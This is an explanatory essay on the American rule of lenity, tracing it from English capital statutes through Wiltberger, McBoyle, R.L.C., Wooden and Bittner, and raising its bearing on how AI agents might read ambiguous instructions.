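# The Rule of Lenity and Resolving Ambiguity Toward the Less Drastic Reading

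## What the rule of lenity says

Under the rule of lenity, a principle of criminal law, a court reads an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If the words can have two meanings, and the defendant is guilty under only one, the court adopts the other. The rule came to the United States from England, where it is centuries old. It is still sometimes called strict construction, though that older name properly refers to a stronger idea, that a penal statute covers only what its words clearly cover. Courts apply lenity to punishments as well as to crimes, so a defendant who is plainly guilty may still benefit when the statute is ambiguous about the length of the sentence. Some American states have passed statutes against the rule, which Thumma describes in *State Anti-Lenity Statutes and Judicial Resistance*. Federal judges accept the rule but disagree about how ambiguous a statute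 must be for it to apply.

The rule is relevant to people who design AI agents because an agent faces a similar task. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out work on someone's behalf, such as editing files, sending messages or placing orders. Its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, gives it instructions in ordinary language, and some of those instructions will have more than one meaning. The agent has to act on one reading or another, perhaps with nobody watching. Courts have a long written record of choosing between readings of words that came from someone with authority, including what they did when every other method of choosing had failed. Whether any of that suits an AI agent depends on how the legal rule works.

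### A statute with two readings

An invented statute reads, "No passenger may carry aboard a ferry a knife or tool with a blade longer than ten centimetres," and sets a penalty of up to one year in prison. A passenger boards with a pocketknife that has a six-centimetre blade.

The passenger's guilt depends on which words the phrase about the blade limits. The broad reading, which covers more cases, applies the phrase only to "tool", so the statute bans knives of any size and she is guilty. The narrow reading applies it to "knife" as well, so the statute bans only long-bladed knives and tools, and she has done nothing wrong. Both readings are reasonable, since a legislature might fear all knives but only the larger tools, or it might want one length limit for anything with a blade. A court that found the two equally plausible would apply lenity and hold that the statute does not cover the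 pocketknife.

Lenity lets a court adopt the narrow reading only if it is a plausible reading of the words. The rule does not help a passenger with a twenty-centimetre hunting knife, who is guilty on either reading. Nor is it based on sympathy for a particular defendant, since the reading a court adopts for one passenger will govern the next one too. Harawa, in *Reviving lenity* (2025), describes the rule as settling who bears the risk of uncertainty in the criminal law, and under lenity the government does.

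### Who decides what

If the ferry statute were federal, Congress would have written it and fixed the penalty. A federal prosecutor would decide whether to bring a charge, and bringing one would commit the government to a reading under which the passenger is guilty. The trial judge would decide what the statute means, because meaning is a question of law, and instruct the jury accordingly. The jury would decide the facts, such as whether the knife was hers and how long the blade was. If the jury convicted her, the judge would set the sentence within the limits of the law. She could then argue that the judge misread the statute, first to a court of appeals and then, if it agreed to hear her, to the Supreme Court, whose reading of a federal statute binds every other court. Congress could respond by amending the statute for the future.

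So two different doubts can help a defendant. A jury must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt about the facts. Lenity concerns doubt about the law, which is the judge's business. (The two are easy to confuse, partly because some judges also use the words "reasonable doubt" for the amount of legal uncertainty that lenity requires.)

*Thompson v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2025, illustrates this division of labour. The defendant had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. While disputing the bill, he told the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) that he had borrowed $110,000. He argued that this statement was at worst misleading, because one of the loans was for that amount. Prosecutors charged him under a provision that makes it a crime to make a "false statement" to the FDIC, and the court of appeals upheld his conviction because it read the provision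 to cover misleading statements too. The Supreme Court disagreed, since a misleading statement can be true. The justices relied mainly on the text and structure of the statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's survey *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* (2025). Congress has used the word "misleading" in other statutes and can add it to this one.

### Ambiguity and vagueness

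Judges call a statute "ambiguous" or "unclear" in at least two different situations, and lenity fits one of them better than the other.

A text is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct possible meanings. Eidelson and Stephenson (2023), in *The Incompatibility of Substantive Canons and Textualism*, give the example of a federal law that capped the debt of Guam, a US territory, at ten percent of the "aggregate tax valuation" of property there. "Tax valuation" might mean the appraised value of the property, which is its market value, or the assessed value, which local tax law determines. Whoever wrote the phrase presumably had one of these in mind, and the phrase alone did not reveal which. When the question reached the Supreme Court in *Limtiaco v. Camacho* (2007), the majority thought assessed value the more natural reading, while the dissenters thought the text a "coin toss". (The case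 concerned public debt and not crime, so lenity had no part in it.)

A term is vague when it lacks a clear boundary. For example, the US Patent Act imposes liability on anyone who supplies "a substantial portion" of the components of a patented invention for assembly abroad, but it is unclear whether a third is substantial. As Eidelson and Stephenson point out, nobody who chose that word can have had an exact fraction in mind, so a court has to draw the line itself.

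The ferry statute is ambiguous about how far back the blade phrase reaches and vague about whether a letter opener counts as a "knife." Lenity suits ambiguity well because the court has only a few readings to choose from, one narrower than the rest. A vague word leaves a continuous range of places to draw the line, and a criminal statute that is vague enough may be unconstitutional.

Many real disputes fall in between. The standard teaching example is a park rule, "No vehicles in the park", which lawyers have argued over for decades. "Vehicle" has separate senses (painters use it for the liquid that carries a pigment), and its ordinary sense also has unclear limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023) lists some of the hard cases: bicycles, golf carts, an ambulance on call, and a Second World War truck that the city wants to mount on a pedestal as a memorial.

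### The order in which a court works

In the pocketknife case, a judge would typically start with the text before considering lenity, though no statute fixes this sequence and judges vary it. The judge would first ask what "knife", "tool" and "blade" ordinarily mean. Dictionaries and common usage often settle a case at this point, but they do not settle this one because the difficulty lies in the grammar rather than in any single word.

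Judges next look at context and structure, meaning the rest of the statute and how its parts fit together. Suppose another section of the ferry law allows the shop on board to sell pocketknives to passengers. The broad reading would then make a criminal of every customer who bought one and kept it in a pocket, and most judges would not need to look further. Suppose instead that the rest of the law doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

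The judge then turns to the canons of construction, the rules of thumb for reading legal texts. One of the two families, the semantic canons, consists of generalisations about how people use language. Two of these bear directly on the pocketknife. Under the rule of the last antecedent, a limiting phrase attaches only to the item just before it. Under the series-qualifier canon, a modifier that follows a list of similar items applies to all of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) gives a Supreme Court example of each. In the first, a law raised the penalty for offenders with a prior conviction for "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor". The Court attached "involving a minor" to the last offence alone, so a conviction for the sexual abuse of an adult counted. In the second, a law defined an autodialer as equipment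 that can store or produce telephone numbers "using" a number generator, and the Court applied the closing phrase to both verbs. Which canon prevails depends on the punctuation, the structure of the sentence and how alike the listed items are. In the ferry statute, the last-antecedent rule favours conviction and the series-qualifier canon favours acquittal, and it is hard to see a decisive reason to prefer either.

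The next step after the linguistic canons is to consider purpose, which is the problem the legislature was trying to solve, and legislative history, which is the record of its deliberations in committee reports, floor speeches and earlier drafts. Judges differ most over this step, largely because they hold different theories of their job. Textualists believe that a judge should enforce what a reasonable reader would take the enacted words to mean, even if the legislators may have meant something else. Purposivists believe that a judge should ask what a reasonable legislature was trying to achieve with the statute and choose the reading that advances it. In the park example, Justice Antonin Scalia, the best-known textualist, read "vehicle" to mean a "sizable wheeled conveyance". That reading let bicycles in and kept ambulances out, and he declined to ask case by case whether an exclusion served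 quiet or safety. A purposivist would have asked that question and could more easily have let the ambulance in.

The second family, the substantive canons, favours an outcome for reasons of policy or principle and not only of language. It includes lenity and the presumption against reading a federal statute so that it intrudes on the traditional powers of the states. Lenity rests on concerns about fair warning to the public and about who is entitled to create crimes, not on a guess that the legislature probably meant the narrower reading. In the ferry case, a court applying lenity acquits even though the legislature quite possibly meant the broader reading.

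This makes substantive canons awkward for textualists. Eidelson and Stephenson argue that whenever such a canon affects a decision, it moves the court away from the result that the language alone would have produced, and a textualist is supposed to follow the language. Scalia himself called these canons "dice-loading rules". Eidelson and Stephenson do not accept the common defence that a court may use them when, and only when, the text gives no clear answer. The Guam case suggests part of the difficulty with that defence. The textualists on the Court admitted that "tax valuation" had no established definition, but still chose the reading they thought fit the language better. A judge who does this in criminal cases will seldom find the readings evenly enough matched to apply lenity.

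### Why the place of lenity in that order matters

If lenity comes last, any earlier step may resolve the doubt before the rule can apply. Suppose that in the pocketknife case, where the two linguistic canons conflict, a committee report explains that the drafters wanted no knives of any kind on ferries after a stabbing. Two judges who both say they follow the rule of lenity could then reach opposite results. One consults the report before turning to lenity, finds the ambiguity resolved, and upholds the conviction. The other applies lenity as soon as the text and the canons fail to settle the meaning, so the passenger goes free without the judge ever consulting the report.

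The Supreme Court divided over this point in 1992. A sixteen-year-old, R.L.C., had stolen a car with another boy after a night of drinking and struck a second car, killing a two-year-old girl. Federal law capped his detention at the longest prison term "authorized" for an adult in his position. That could mean the three years allowed by the involuntary manslaughter statute, or the 21-month maximum a comparable adult would have faced under the federal sentencing guidelines, which then bound judges in ordinary cases.

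R.L.C. got the shorter term, but the justices in the majority had different reasons. Justice David Souter (1992), in *United States v. R.L.C.*, writing for four justices on this point, looked beyond the text to earlier versions of the provision and its legislative history, and concluded that Congress had meant to align juvenile and adult maximums. This resolved the ambiguity, so he did not need lenity, which he reserved for cases where reasonable doubt remains after a court has consulted all of those sources. Scalia, joined by two colleagues, thought that once the text proved ambiguous, the Court had to adopt the lenient reading and could not use legislative history to justify the harsher one. He could find only one earlier case in which the Court had used such history to resolve a statute's ambiguity against a defendant.

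Since the history happened to favour R.L.C., the disagreement cost him nothing. It would cost the ferry passenger up to a year in prison.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *R.L.C.* decision, Justice Clarence Thomas joined Scalia but wrote separately with a slightly different emphasis. Facial ambiguity alone does not trigger lenity, he wrote, because a court must first apply its settled rules of construction. The law presumes that citizens know the statutes, and Thomas was willing to presume that they also know the Court decisions containing those rules, since both are law. He saw little justification for extending this legal fiction to committee reports and floor statements, which are not law. *Restoring the Historical Rule of Lenity as a Canon* (Hopwood, 2020) attributes a similar sequence to American courts before the 1970s, in which they first considered text, linguistic canons and structure,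 then applied lenity if reasonable doubt remained.

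## Wiltberger: the rule's origins and justifications

The sequence that Scalia and Thomas preferred in *R.L.C.* comes from English cases about hanging. Medieval English law punished most felonies with death. A defendant could escape execution through benefit of clergy, originally a privilege that moved clergymen from the king's courts to the milder church courts. Judges came to test whether defendants were clergymen by asking them to read a Bible passage, and as literacy spread, many laymen passed. From the end of the fifteenth century, Parliament responded by removing the benefit from one felony after another, so that conviction meant death even for defendants who could read. By the seventeenth century, Thumma reports, people could hang for picking pockets or for "being in the company of gypsies".

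Judges responded by reading the capital statutes very narrowly, and juries and prosecutors helped. Livingston Hall's 1935 history of the rule, which Thumma quotes, describes juries that acquitted against the evidence and prosecutors who dropped the capital charge if the defendant would plead guilty to a lesser offense.

The best-known examples come from William Blackstone, whose lectures taught law to generations of English and American lawyers. He gave the rule in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765): "Penal statutes must be construed strictly." A statute of 1547 took benefit of clergy away from people convicted of stealing "horses". The judges thought the plural did not cover a man who stole only one horse, and a new act closed the gap the following year. Two centuries later Parliament made it a capital crime to steal "sheep, or other cattle". "Cattle" then meant farm livestock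 in general, but the judges considered "or other cattle" much too loose to justify a death sentence and confined the act to sheep. In its next session Parliament extended the act to "bulls, cows, oxen, steers, bullocks, heifers, calves, and lambs".

Solan (1998), in *Law, Language, and Lenity*, points out that the horse statute was ambiguous and the cattle statute vague, but the judges treated the two problems alike. They ignored context that would have resolved either one, since Parliament obviously did not mean to spare a thief who stole only one horse. Solan sees the early rule as a way to thwart the legislature, which fairly describes its effect. Blackstone's account is a little less combative, because in it the judges themselves "procured" the second horse act. He also justified strictness on grounds unrelated to mercy, writing that English liberty did not allow a judge in a criminal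 case to go beyond the letter of the law, and that the Crown could pardon if the letter was too harsh.

American courts adopted the rule almost at once. Thumma finds it in New Jersey in 1790, and Shadgett (2022), in *Unified Approach to Lenity*, cites a federal decision from South Carolina in 1794. But the death penalty was ceasing to be the usual punishment for serious crime. As Johnson (2025) observes in *Major-Questions Lenity*, the rule needed a justification that did not depend on the death penalty, and Chief Justice John Marshall supplied one in 1820.

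### A killing on a Chinese river

Peter Wiltberger captained the *Benjamin Rush*, an American merchant ship anchored in the river below Canton. *United States v. Wiltberger* (1819), the trial report from the Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, says that a seaman named Peters complained about an order to go aloft. The captain called him down, the two argued, and Wiltberger hit him on the head with a large oak stave. Peters never spoke again and died about eighteen hours later. The defence blamed his death on samchoo, a Chinese spirit he had been drinking, and argued in the alternative that the captain had acted in self-defence. The jury convicted Wiltberger of manslaughter, on the condition that the court had jurisdiction over a killing there. The judges disagreed about jurisdiction and sent the question to the Supreme Court.

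The difficulty was that the Crimes Act of 1790 covered fewer places for manslaughter than for murder. Section 12 punished manslaughter "upon the high seas" with up to three years in prison and a fine. Section 8, which dealt with murder and robbery, applied "upon the high seas, or in any river, haven, basin or bay" outside the jurisdiction of a state. The *Benjamin Rush* was thirty-five miles above the river's mouth, in water half a mile wide and usually fresh, so section 8 would have covered the killing if it had been murder.

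The government argued that the sea extends as far as the tide, but it relied mainly on the Act as a whole. Murder and manslaughter are both homicide, and Congress had named the same places for both on land, so the government found it hard to believe that Congress wanted different places on water. Elsewhere in the Act, Congress limited treason to people "owing allegiance to the United States" but omitted that phrase from the next section, on concealing treason, where everyone agreed that the limit still applied. The Attorney General asked the Court to read section 8's list of waters into section 12 in the same way. The government added that China left crimes between foreigners to their own governments, so the captain would go unpunished if American courts had no jurisdiction.

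In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Wiltberger* (1820), Marshall wrote for a unanimous Court that "high seas", in ordinary speech, could never include a narrow river in the interior of a country. He then rejected the government's comparisons with other sections of the statute. Treason is by definition a breach of allegiance, so it made no difference that the first section mentioned allegiance and the second did not. In any case, he thought restraining general words in a penal statute was different from enlarging particular ones. The sections on land helped the captain, because Congress had wanted murder and manslaughter to cover the same places there and had listed those places in both sections. For manslaughter on water, Congress had named only the high seas.

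Marshall conceded it was "extremely improbable" that Congress had meant to treat the two crimes differently, but wrote that "probability is not a guide" a court can safely follow when reading a penal statute. Congress had not made this killing a federal crime, and the Court could not enlarge the statute to cover it.

Marshall added a caveat that later courts have quoted as often as the rule: judges should not read penal laws "so strictly as to defeat the obvious intention of the legislature". This can be reconciled with his refusal to follow a nearly certain guess about Congress's wishes, because he thought courts had to find intention in the statute's words. On that view, a judge may not read a word more narrowly than its ordinary meaning, as the English judges did with "cattle", or more broadly because the legislature would probably have liked the result.

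Solan notes that nobody in the case had asked for an unnaturally narrow reading, so the caveat did not affect the outcome. He also doubts that *Wiltberger* was technically a lenity case, since "high seas" was clear enough without any special rule, and he seems right. The caveat did matter in 1838, after another captain was convicted of unjustifiably imprisoning his ship's chief officer. The statute protected "any one or more of the crew", and the defence argued that officers are not crew. Justice Joseph Story looked at dictionaries and other statutes, concluded that "crew" in its general sense meant the whole ship's company, and let the conviction stand. He did not think strict construction required him to choose the narrowest possible meaning of a word.

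### Fair notice

Marshall gave two reasons for the rule. One was "the tenderness of the law for the rights of individuals", and the other was that the power to punish belongs to the legislature. He did not explain the first. Johnson thinks he may have meant individual liberty in general. Later judges and scholars have usually connected the phrase with fair notice, the principle that people must be able to learn from the law what is punishable, although Marshall did not mention warning.

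The classic statement of fair notice came in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). McBoyle had transported an aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma, knowing it was stolen. A federal law of 1919 made it a crime to take a stolen motor vehicle across state lines, and its definition of "motor vehicle" included any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane fits those words, but Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reversed the conviction because in everyday speech "vehicle" calls up a picture of something that moves on land. He admitted that a criminal is unlikely to study the statute before he murders or steals, but thought it reasonable to give the world a fair warning "in language that the common world will understand".

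The obvious objection is that offenders do not read statutes, which Holmes had half conceded. McBoyle did not need to read one to know that stealing aeroplanes is wrong. Solan is equally sure that Wiltberger did not check the limits of federal jurisdiction before he picked up the stave. The fiction that offenders read statutes becomes harder to defend when judges use it to exclude legislative history, as Thomas did in *R.L.C.* Solan answers that a defendant who had mastered the criminal code, case law, dictionaries and canons could also understand the Congressional Record.

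Defenders of fair notice reply that some defendants do read the law, or pay someone to read it. Solan mentions industrial polluters, whom the courts expect to know the Clean Water Act. A clearer statute can change what such a business does. Justice John Marshall Harlan gave a different reply in his dissent in a 1966 case about oil spilled into a river. He thought fair play called for clear criminal laws, regardless of who reads them, and that definite wording gives prosecutors less room to choose their targets. Solan takes up the point about prosecutors, noting that they and judges read the statute too. In his view, the content and source of the notice matter more than its audience.

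The reply about businesses preserves the fair notice rationale but covers only part of the criminal law, while Harlan's point about prosecutors covers far more but is no longer about notice. If an unclear statute is a problem because officials can use it to punish what nobody clearly outlawed, then the objection is about who made the rule, and it hardly matters whether the defendant was surprised. Solan accepts that fair notice often reduces to legislative supremacy in this way, though he would rather keep the two separate.

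### Legislative supremacy

In *Wiltberger*, Marshall wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that "it is the legislature, not the court, which is to define a crime." This mattered in 1820 because English judges had created many crimes through their own decisions, and American state courts still enforced these common-law crimes. Federal prosecutors had also tried to enforce them, charging two Connecticut newspaper publishers with libel for reporting that President Thomas Jefferson and Congress had secretly voted two million dollars for Napoleon. No federal statute then in force made such a libel a crime. In *United States v. Hudson* (1812), the Supreme Court held that the federal courts could not try the case, because Congress "must first make an act a crime, affix a punishment to it" and say which court has jurisdiction.

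Strict construction keeps judges from evading *Hudson*'s ban on common-law crimes. If Marshall had extended "high seas" to the river because manslaughter there is just as bad, he would have been creating a common-law crime and calling it interpretation. He warned against punishing an act that Congress had not listed merely because it was "of equal atrocity, or of kindred character" with one that it had. Johnson, following the legal scholar Dan Kahan, reads *Wiltberger* as a deliberate companion to *Hudson*. On this reading, Congress had both the right and the duty to define federal crimes, however inconvenient the gaps. (Kahan himself believes that Congress has in practice delegated much of this work to the courts.) The rule that English judges had used against Parliament thus became a limit on judges in America.

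Price (2004), in *The Rule of Lenity as a Rule of Structure*, defends lenity on the related ground that it makes criminal justice more democratically accountable. If courts will extend an unclear statute to whatever conduct seems bad enough, legislators can vote for vague language without telling voters whom it will send to prison. A narrow reading returns the choice to the legislature, where members have to vote on it in public. Lenity therefore serves a purpose even when the defendant knew he was doing wrong, which is where the fair notice justification is weakest.

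### A case that divides them

Suppose the ferry company from the earlier example hangs a sign at the gangway warning that the law bans knives of any length and that anyone who carries one aboard faces a year in prison. The local prosecutor has told the newspapers the same thing. A passenger reads the sign and boards anyway with her six-centimetre pocketknife.

She was warned more clearly than almost any defendant is, so she has no fair-notice complaint. Legislative supremacy still favours acquitting her, because the statute remains ambiguous and neither a ferry company nor a prosecutor can make something a crime by announcing it.

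If there were no sign or announcement, but a committee report proved beyond doubt that the legislature meant to ban every knife, fair notice would favour acquittal, because no ordinary passenger would have seen the report. Legislative supremacy would be harder to apply, because it can mean two things. If it means that courts should carry out what the legislature decided, the passenger is guilty. But Marshall held that courts may punish only what the enacted words authorise, and on that reading the report cannot make up for unclear wording.

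A similar division arose in a real case, *Moskal v. United States* (1990), in which a man had dealt across state lines in genuine car titles that contained false information. The statute covered "falsely made" securities. Solan argues that an ordinary modern reader would take the phrase to include documents made with false information, so Moskal had notice. But when Congress enacted the law in 1939, "falsely made" was a synonym for counterfeit, and Congress very probably had only forgeries in mind. The Court upheld the conviction. Solan finds the decision defensible but thinks Scalia's dissent probably made the stronger argument.

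*Wiltberger* depends almost entirely on legislative supremacy. Beating a sailor to death is a crime almost everywhere, and the captain could not claim that the law had misled him about that. The question was whether Congress had given an American court the power to try him. Solan would therefore accept more linguistic doubt in a case about jurisdiction than in one about whether the conduct was criminal, if both the text and the history supported the broader reading.

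### The turn to purpose

Strict construction remained the ordinary approach in federal courts through the nineteenth century. In 1850 the Supreme Court called it settled that all reasonable doubts about a penal statute's meaning should favour the defendant. Judges of that period seldom looked at legislative history, so doubts that the text left open usually remained unresolved.

That habit changed slowly at first and then quickly. Solan searched for Supreme Court cases in which a justice referred to legislative history and found 3 from the 1890s, 46 from the 1910s and 154 from the 1930s. Since the Court's mix of cases also changed, his figures for a single statute are better evidence. The Court interpreted the Interstate Commerce Act, which regulated the railways, in eleven cases during the 1890s and used legislative history in none of them. In the 1930s it did so in 21 of 57 cases. The change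 came partly because Congress was passing more regulatory laws, whose terms had no settled common-law meaning for judges to rely on.

The new materials weakened strict construction even before anyone attacked it, because they often removed the doubt on which the rule depended. Many judges also came to see the rule as an obstacle to carrying out a statute's purpose. Johnson lists several decisions from the 1940s in which the Court refused to let the rule override "common sense" or "evident statutory purpose". One of them repeated Marshall's caveat about obvious intention, although judges now looked for intention in many places besides the statute's words.

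Justice Felix Frankfurter gave the weakened rule its modern form in *United States v. Universal C.I.T. Credit Corp.* (1952). Prosecutors had divided a company's breaches of federal wage and hours law into thirty-two separate offences. Frankfurter agreed with the company that Congress had meant to punish a course of conduct as one offence, but he also wrote that a court facing an unclear statute could use "all the light relevantly shed" on Congress's purpose. He cited Marshall, who had written in an 1805 civil case about a bankrupt's debts that a mind labouring to find a statute's design "seizes everything from which aid can be derived". Marshall is unlikely to have meant committee reports, since the English courts of his day refused to consider a bill's history in Parliament. Solan accuses Frankfurter of having "literally fabricated history" to make a new rule look old. The accusation carries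 some weight because Solan prefers Frankfurter's version of the rule to Marshall's.

The rule got its name three years later, in *Bell v. United States* (1955). A man had driven two women across a state line on one trip, in violation of a law against transporting women for immoral purposes, and the Court had to decide whether he had committed one offence or two. Frankfurter found nothing in the statute or elsewhere to settle it, and wrote that the Court should resolve the ambiguity "in favor of lenity", which meant that the man had committed one offence.

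In *Callanan v. United States* (1961), the Court upheld consecutive sentences for extortion and for conspiring to commit it. Frankfurter wrote that lenity "comes into operation at the end of the process" of working out what Congress meant. Lenity had already become a tiebreaker by the 1970s, the decade to which Hopwood dates the rule's serious weakening and in which the Court asked for "grievous ambiguity" in *Huddleston v. United States* (1974).

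## Wooden: how much doubt is enough

The Court in *Huddleston* did not explain what makes an ambiguity "grievous". Nearly fifty years later, in *Wooden*, a case about a man who had burgled a storage building, Justices Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh disagreed about whether an ambiguity has to be grievous before a defendant can benefit from it.

### Ten storage units

In 1997 William Dale Wooden and three other men broke into a storage facility next door to his home in Dalton, Georgia. Over one evening they crushed the drywall between units and stole from ten of them. Georgia law required prosecutors to charge crimes arising from the same conduct together, so they put ten counts of burglary in a single indictment. Wooden pleaded guilty to all ten, and the judge sentenced him to eight years on each, to run at the same time.

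In November 2014, Wooden let a police officer into his home. The officer saw several guns and knew that Wooden was a felon, who could not lawfully have any. The ordinary maximum for that offence was ten years, and the probation office at first recommended 21 to 27 months. But the Armed Career Criminal Act sets a minimum of fifteen years for anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, including burglary, committed "on occasions different from one another". The trial judge thought that Wooden had begun a new occasion each time he broke into another unit, and sentenced him to 188 months, almost sixteen years. The court of appeals agreed, reasoning that he could not have been in two units at once.

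In the Supreme Court's *Wooden v. United States* (2022), all nine justices voted to reverse. The ten burglaries took place on one occasion, so they counted as one conviction and the fifteen-year minimum did not apply. (Some secondary accounts report the holding backwards.)

Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the main opinion, asked how an ordinary person would describe the evening. Such a person might say that Wooden burgled ten units on one occasion, but would never say that he burgled a unit on ten occasions. A wedding is a single occasion even though the ceremony, the dinner and the dancing follow one another. The government had argued that an occasion is the moment at which someone completes the elements of an offence. Kagan replied that people can hardly ever commit two burglaries or two assaults at exactly the same moment, so almost any separate offences would meet the government's test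 for different occasions. A man who punched three people in a bar brawl could count as a career criminal because of that brawl alone.

For future cases, she told the lower courts to consider how close together the crimes were in time and place, and how similar or intertwined they were. She also relied on history, since Congress had added the words about occasions in 1988, after an appeals court applied the Act to a man with several robbery convictions from one night in one restaurant and the government's own lawyer conceded that this was a mistake. She did not rely on lenity.

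### Gorsuch's case for lenity

Gorsuch agreed that Wooden should win but did not think the answer was obvious. Each storage unit had its own number, and each burglary had a different victim. Wooden could have stopped at every wall. Every judge who considered the case before it reached the Supreme Court thought there was more than one occasion.

Gorsuch expected Kagan's list of factors to work even less well in other cases. Suppose a man sells drugs to the same undercover officer twice, on the same street corner, an hour apart. The place and the similarity of the sales suggest one occasion, while the gap in time suggests two. Kagan had not explained how to weigh the factors, and a fifteen-year sentence could depend on how a court did so. Gorsuch would have decided Wooden's case by lenity, because reasonable people could differ about whether the burglaries happened on one occasion or several.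 That left a reasonable doubt about how the statute applied, and Wooden was entitled to the benefit of it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined this discussion of lenity, although she thought the answer in Wooden's case was clear.

Gorsuch argued against a stricter test for applying lenity by asking readers to imagine that a sheriff seizes their home under a loosely written statute. A judge admits that the law is ambiguous but rules for the sheriff because the ambiguity isn't "grievous". The example works because both usual justifications for lenity apply. The homeowner had no clear warning, and the legislature had not clearly authorised the seizure. Neither justification becomes much weaker if the judge slightly prefers the sheriff's reading.

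Gorsuch also took Scalia's side of the dispute in *R.L.C.* and would not let legislative history or unstated purposes resolve an ambiguity against a defendant.

### Kavanaugh's reply

Kavanaugh joined all of Kagan's opinion and wrote separately to answer Gorsuch. Like Frankfurter, he put lenity at the end of interpretation. He thought a court that uses every other tool first will almost always find the best reading of the statute, so lenity should "rarely if ever" matter. He also objected that any lower threshold for applying lenity would give defendants with identical cases different results, because judges disagree about what is ambiguous.

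The first of these arguments leaves out the doubt a judge may still have about the reading she finds best. She can be quite sure that one reading is better than the other and still think the other has a one-in-three chance of being right. Gorsuch was concerned with the doubt that remains after a court has ranked the readings, while Kavanaugh seems to treat the ranking as settling the question.

Kavanaugh shared Gorsuch's concern for fair notice but thought the presumption of *mens rea*, a guilty mental state, would address it better. That presumption generally requires the government to prove a culpable state of mind for each element of a federal crime, unless Congress has plainly provided otherwise. Kavanaugh was willing to go further for a defendant who did not know about a prohibition and could not reasonably have anticipated it. Courts could require proof that the defendant knew his conduct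 was unlawful, or allow a defence of mistake of law.

The presumption might help the ferry passenger with the six-centimetre pocketknife more than lenity would. If she had no idea that the law banned small knives, she could go free even under a clear statute. But the presumption would not have helped Wooden. He knew that he had broken into ten storage units, and his state of mind could not settle whether that was one occasion or ten. Nor would it have helped Captain Wiltberger, who knew that his ship was in a river. A mental-state requirement protects people who did not realise they were doing wrong. It is of little use when the ambiguity concerns the length of a sentence or the reach of a court's jurisdiction, as it did in several of the best-known lenity cases. Gorsuch regarded the presumption as one application of lenity, not a substitute for it.

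### Four triggers and where they came from

Both justices could cite precedent, because the Supreme Court has described the amount of doubt that lenity requires in at least four ways.

The wording most generous to defendants is "any ambiguity", from *Crandon v. United States* (1990). Boeing had paid five employees who were leaving to take government jobs, and the Court held that the law against supplementing an official's salary did not cover payments made before the employees took office. It added that it should resolve "any ambiguity" that remained in their favour. As Shadgett points out, this came in the final paragraph, after the Court had reached the narrow reading on other grounds. *Crandon* is therefore weak authority for the idea that any ambiguity is enough for lenity to apply.

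*Moskal*, the 1990 case about genuine car titles containing false information, has the "reasonable doubt" formula. The Court let legislative history remove the doubt before lenity could apply, as Souter did two years later in *R.L.C.* This approach is stricter than the one Gorsuch wants, and the defendant, Moskal, lost. The Court also refused to treat disagreement among judges as enough by itself, because one court's overly narrow reading would then bind all the others. That is a fair answer to the part of Gorsuch's argument in *Wooden* that relied on such disagreement.

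The phrase "grievous ambiguity" comes from *Huddleston* (1974). Huddleston, who had a felony conviction, pawned his wife's rifles and lied about his record on the federal form when he redeemed them. The law punished false statements made in connection with the "acquisition" of a firearm, and he argued that he had not acquired the rifles but only got them back. The Court thought redeeming a gun from a pawnshop was plainly an acquisition, and Gorsuch emphasized this in *Wooden*. Since the justices in *Huddleston* found no ambiguity, they did not need to decide how much ambiguity a defendant must show, and what they wrote about it was not binding.

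The fourth formula is the "guess". In *United States v. Wells* (1997), the Court wrote that lenity applies only if a court, having tried everything else, can only guess what Congress intended. The phrase goes back to *Ladner v. United States* (1958), a case about whether a man who wounded two federal officers with one shotgun blast had committed one assault or two. *The Future of Criminal Statutory Interpretation* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes the passage from *Ladner*, in which the Court refused to read a statute to increase a penalty when that reading rested on "no more than a guess".

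The two statements use nearly the same words, but the one in *Wells* turned a protection for defendants into a limit on that protection. In *Ladner*, a harsh reading was defeated if it was a guess, and the justices did not suggest that one resting on slightly more than a guess would be acceptable. Under *Wells*, a defendant could get lenity only if the harsh reading was a guess.

In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the Court combined the two stricter formulas. It held, by five votes to four, that a person "carries" a firearm when it is in the glove compartment or boot of his car. The majority rejected the lenity argument, reasoning that most statutes are ambiguous to some degree, so some ambiguity could not be enough. It required a grievous ambiguity and explained that standard using the "guess" formula from *Wells*.

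Every federal court of appeals has used both the reasonable-doubt and grievous-ambiguity standards at one time or another, according to Harawa, so a defendant's chances may depend on which precedent the judges happen to quote. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, compared the two standards in the *Cargill* litigation over a gun accessory and remarked that the Supreme Court "does not appear to have decided" between them. The Fifth Circuit did not choose either, because it thought the statute, if ambiguous at all, was ambiguous enough to satisfy both.

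### Since *Wooden*

A year after *Wooden*, the Supreme Court had a chance to choose. Alexandru Bittner, an American citizen, had not properly reported more than fifty foreign bank accounts, which had held as much as $16 million. The Bank Secrecy Act allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for a violation that is not wilful. Bittner's case involved five annual reports and, counted year by year, 272 accounts. If each defective report was one violation, he owed at most $50,000, but if each account was a violation, he could owe $2.72 million.

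In *Bittner v. United States* (2023), five Supreme Court justices agreed that the Bank Secrecy Act's penalty for non-wilful reporting violations applied per report, not per account. Gorsuch reasoned in his opinion that the statute imposed a duty to file reports, and that Congress had tied penalties to individual accounts for certain wilful violations but not for other violations. He then turned to lenity to resolve any remaining doubt. He thought it covered all penalties, including civil ones like this. He noted that the government had told the public in its own leaflets that failing to file could bring a penalty of up to $10,000. The Act's criminal provision also uses the word "violating", so on the government's reading a person who wilfully did what Bittner did could face 1,360 years in prison instead of 25.

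Only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the passage on lenity in Gorsuch's opinion, according to SCOTUSblog's case summary of *Bittner v. United States* (2023). The other three members of the majority, including Kavanaugh, joined the rest of the opinion. Sotomayor, who had joined Gorsuch on lenity in *Wooden*, was among the four dissenters. The passage therefore has only two votes and does not settle how much doubt triggers the rule.

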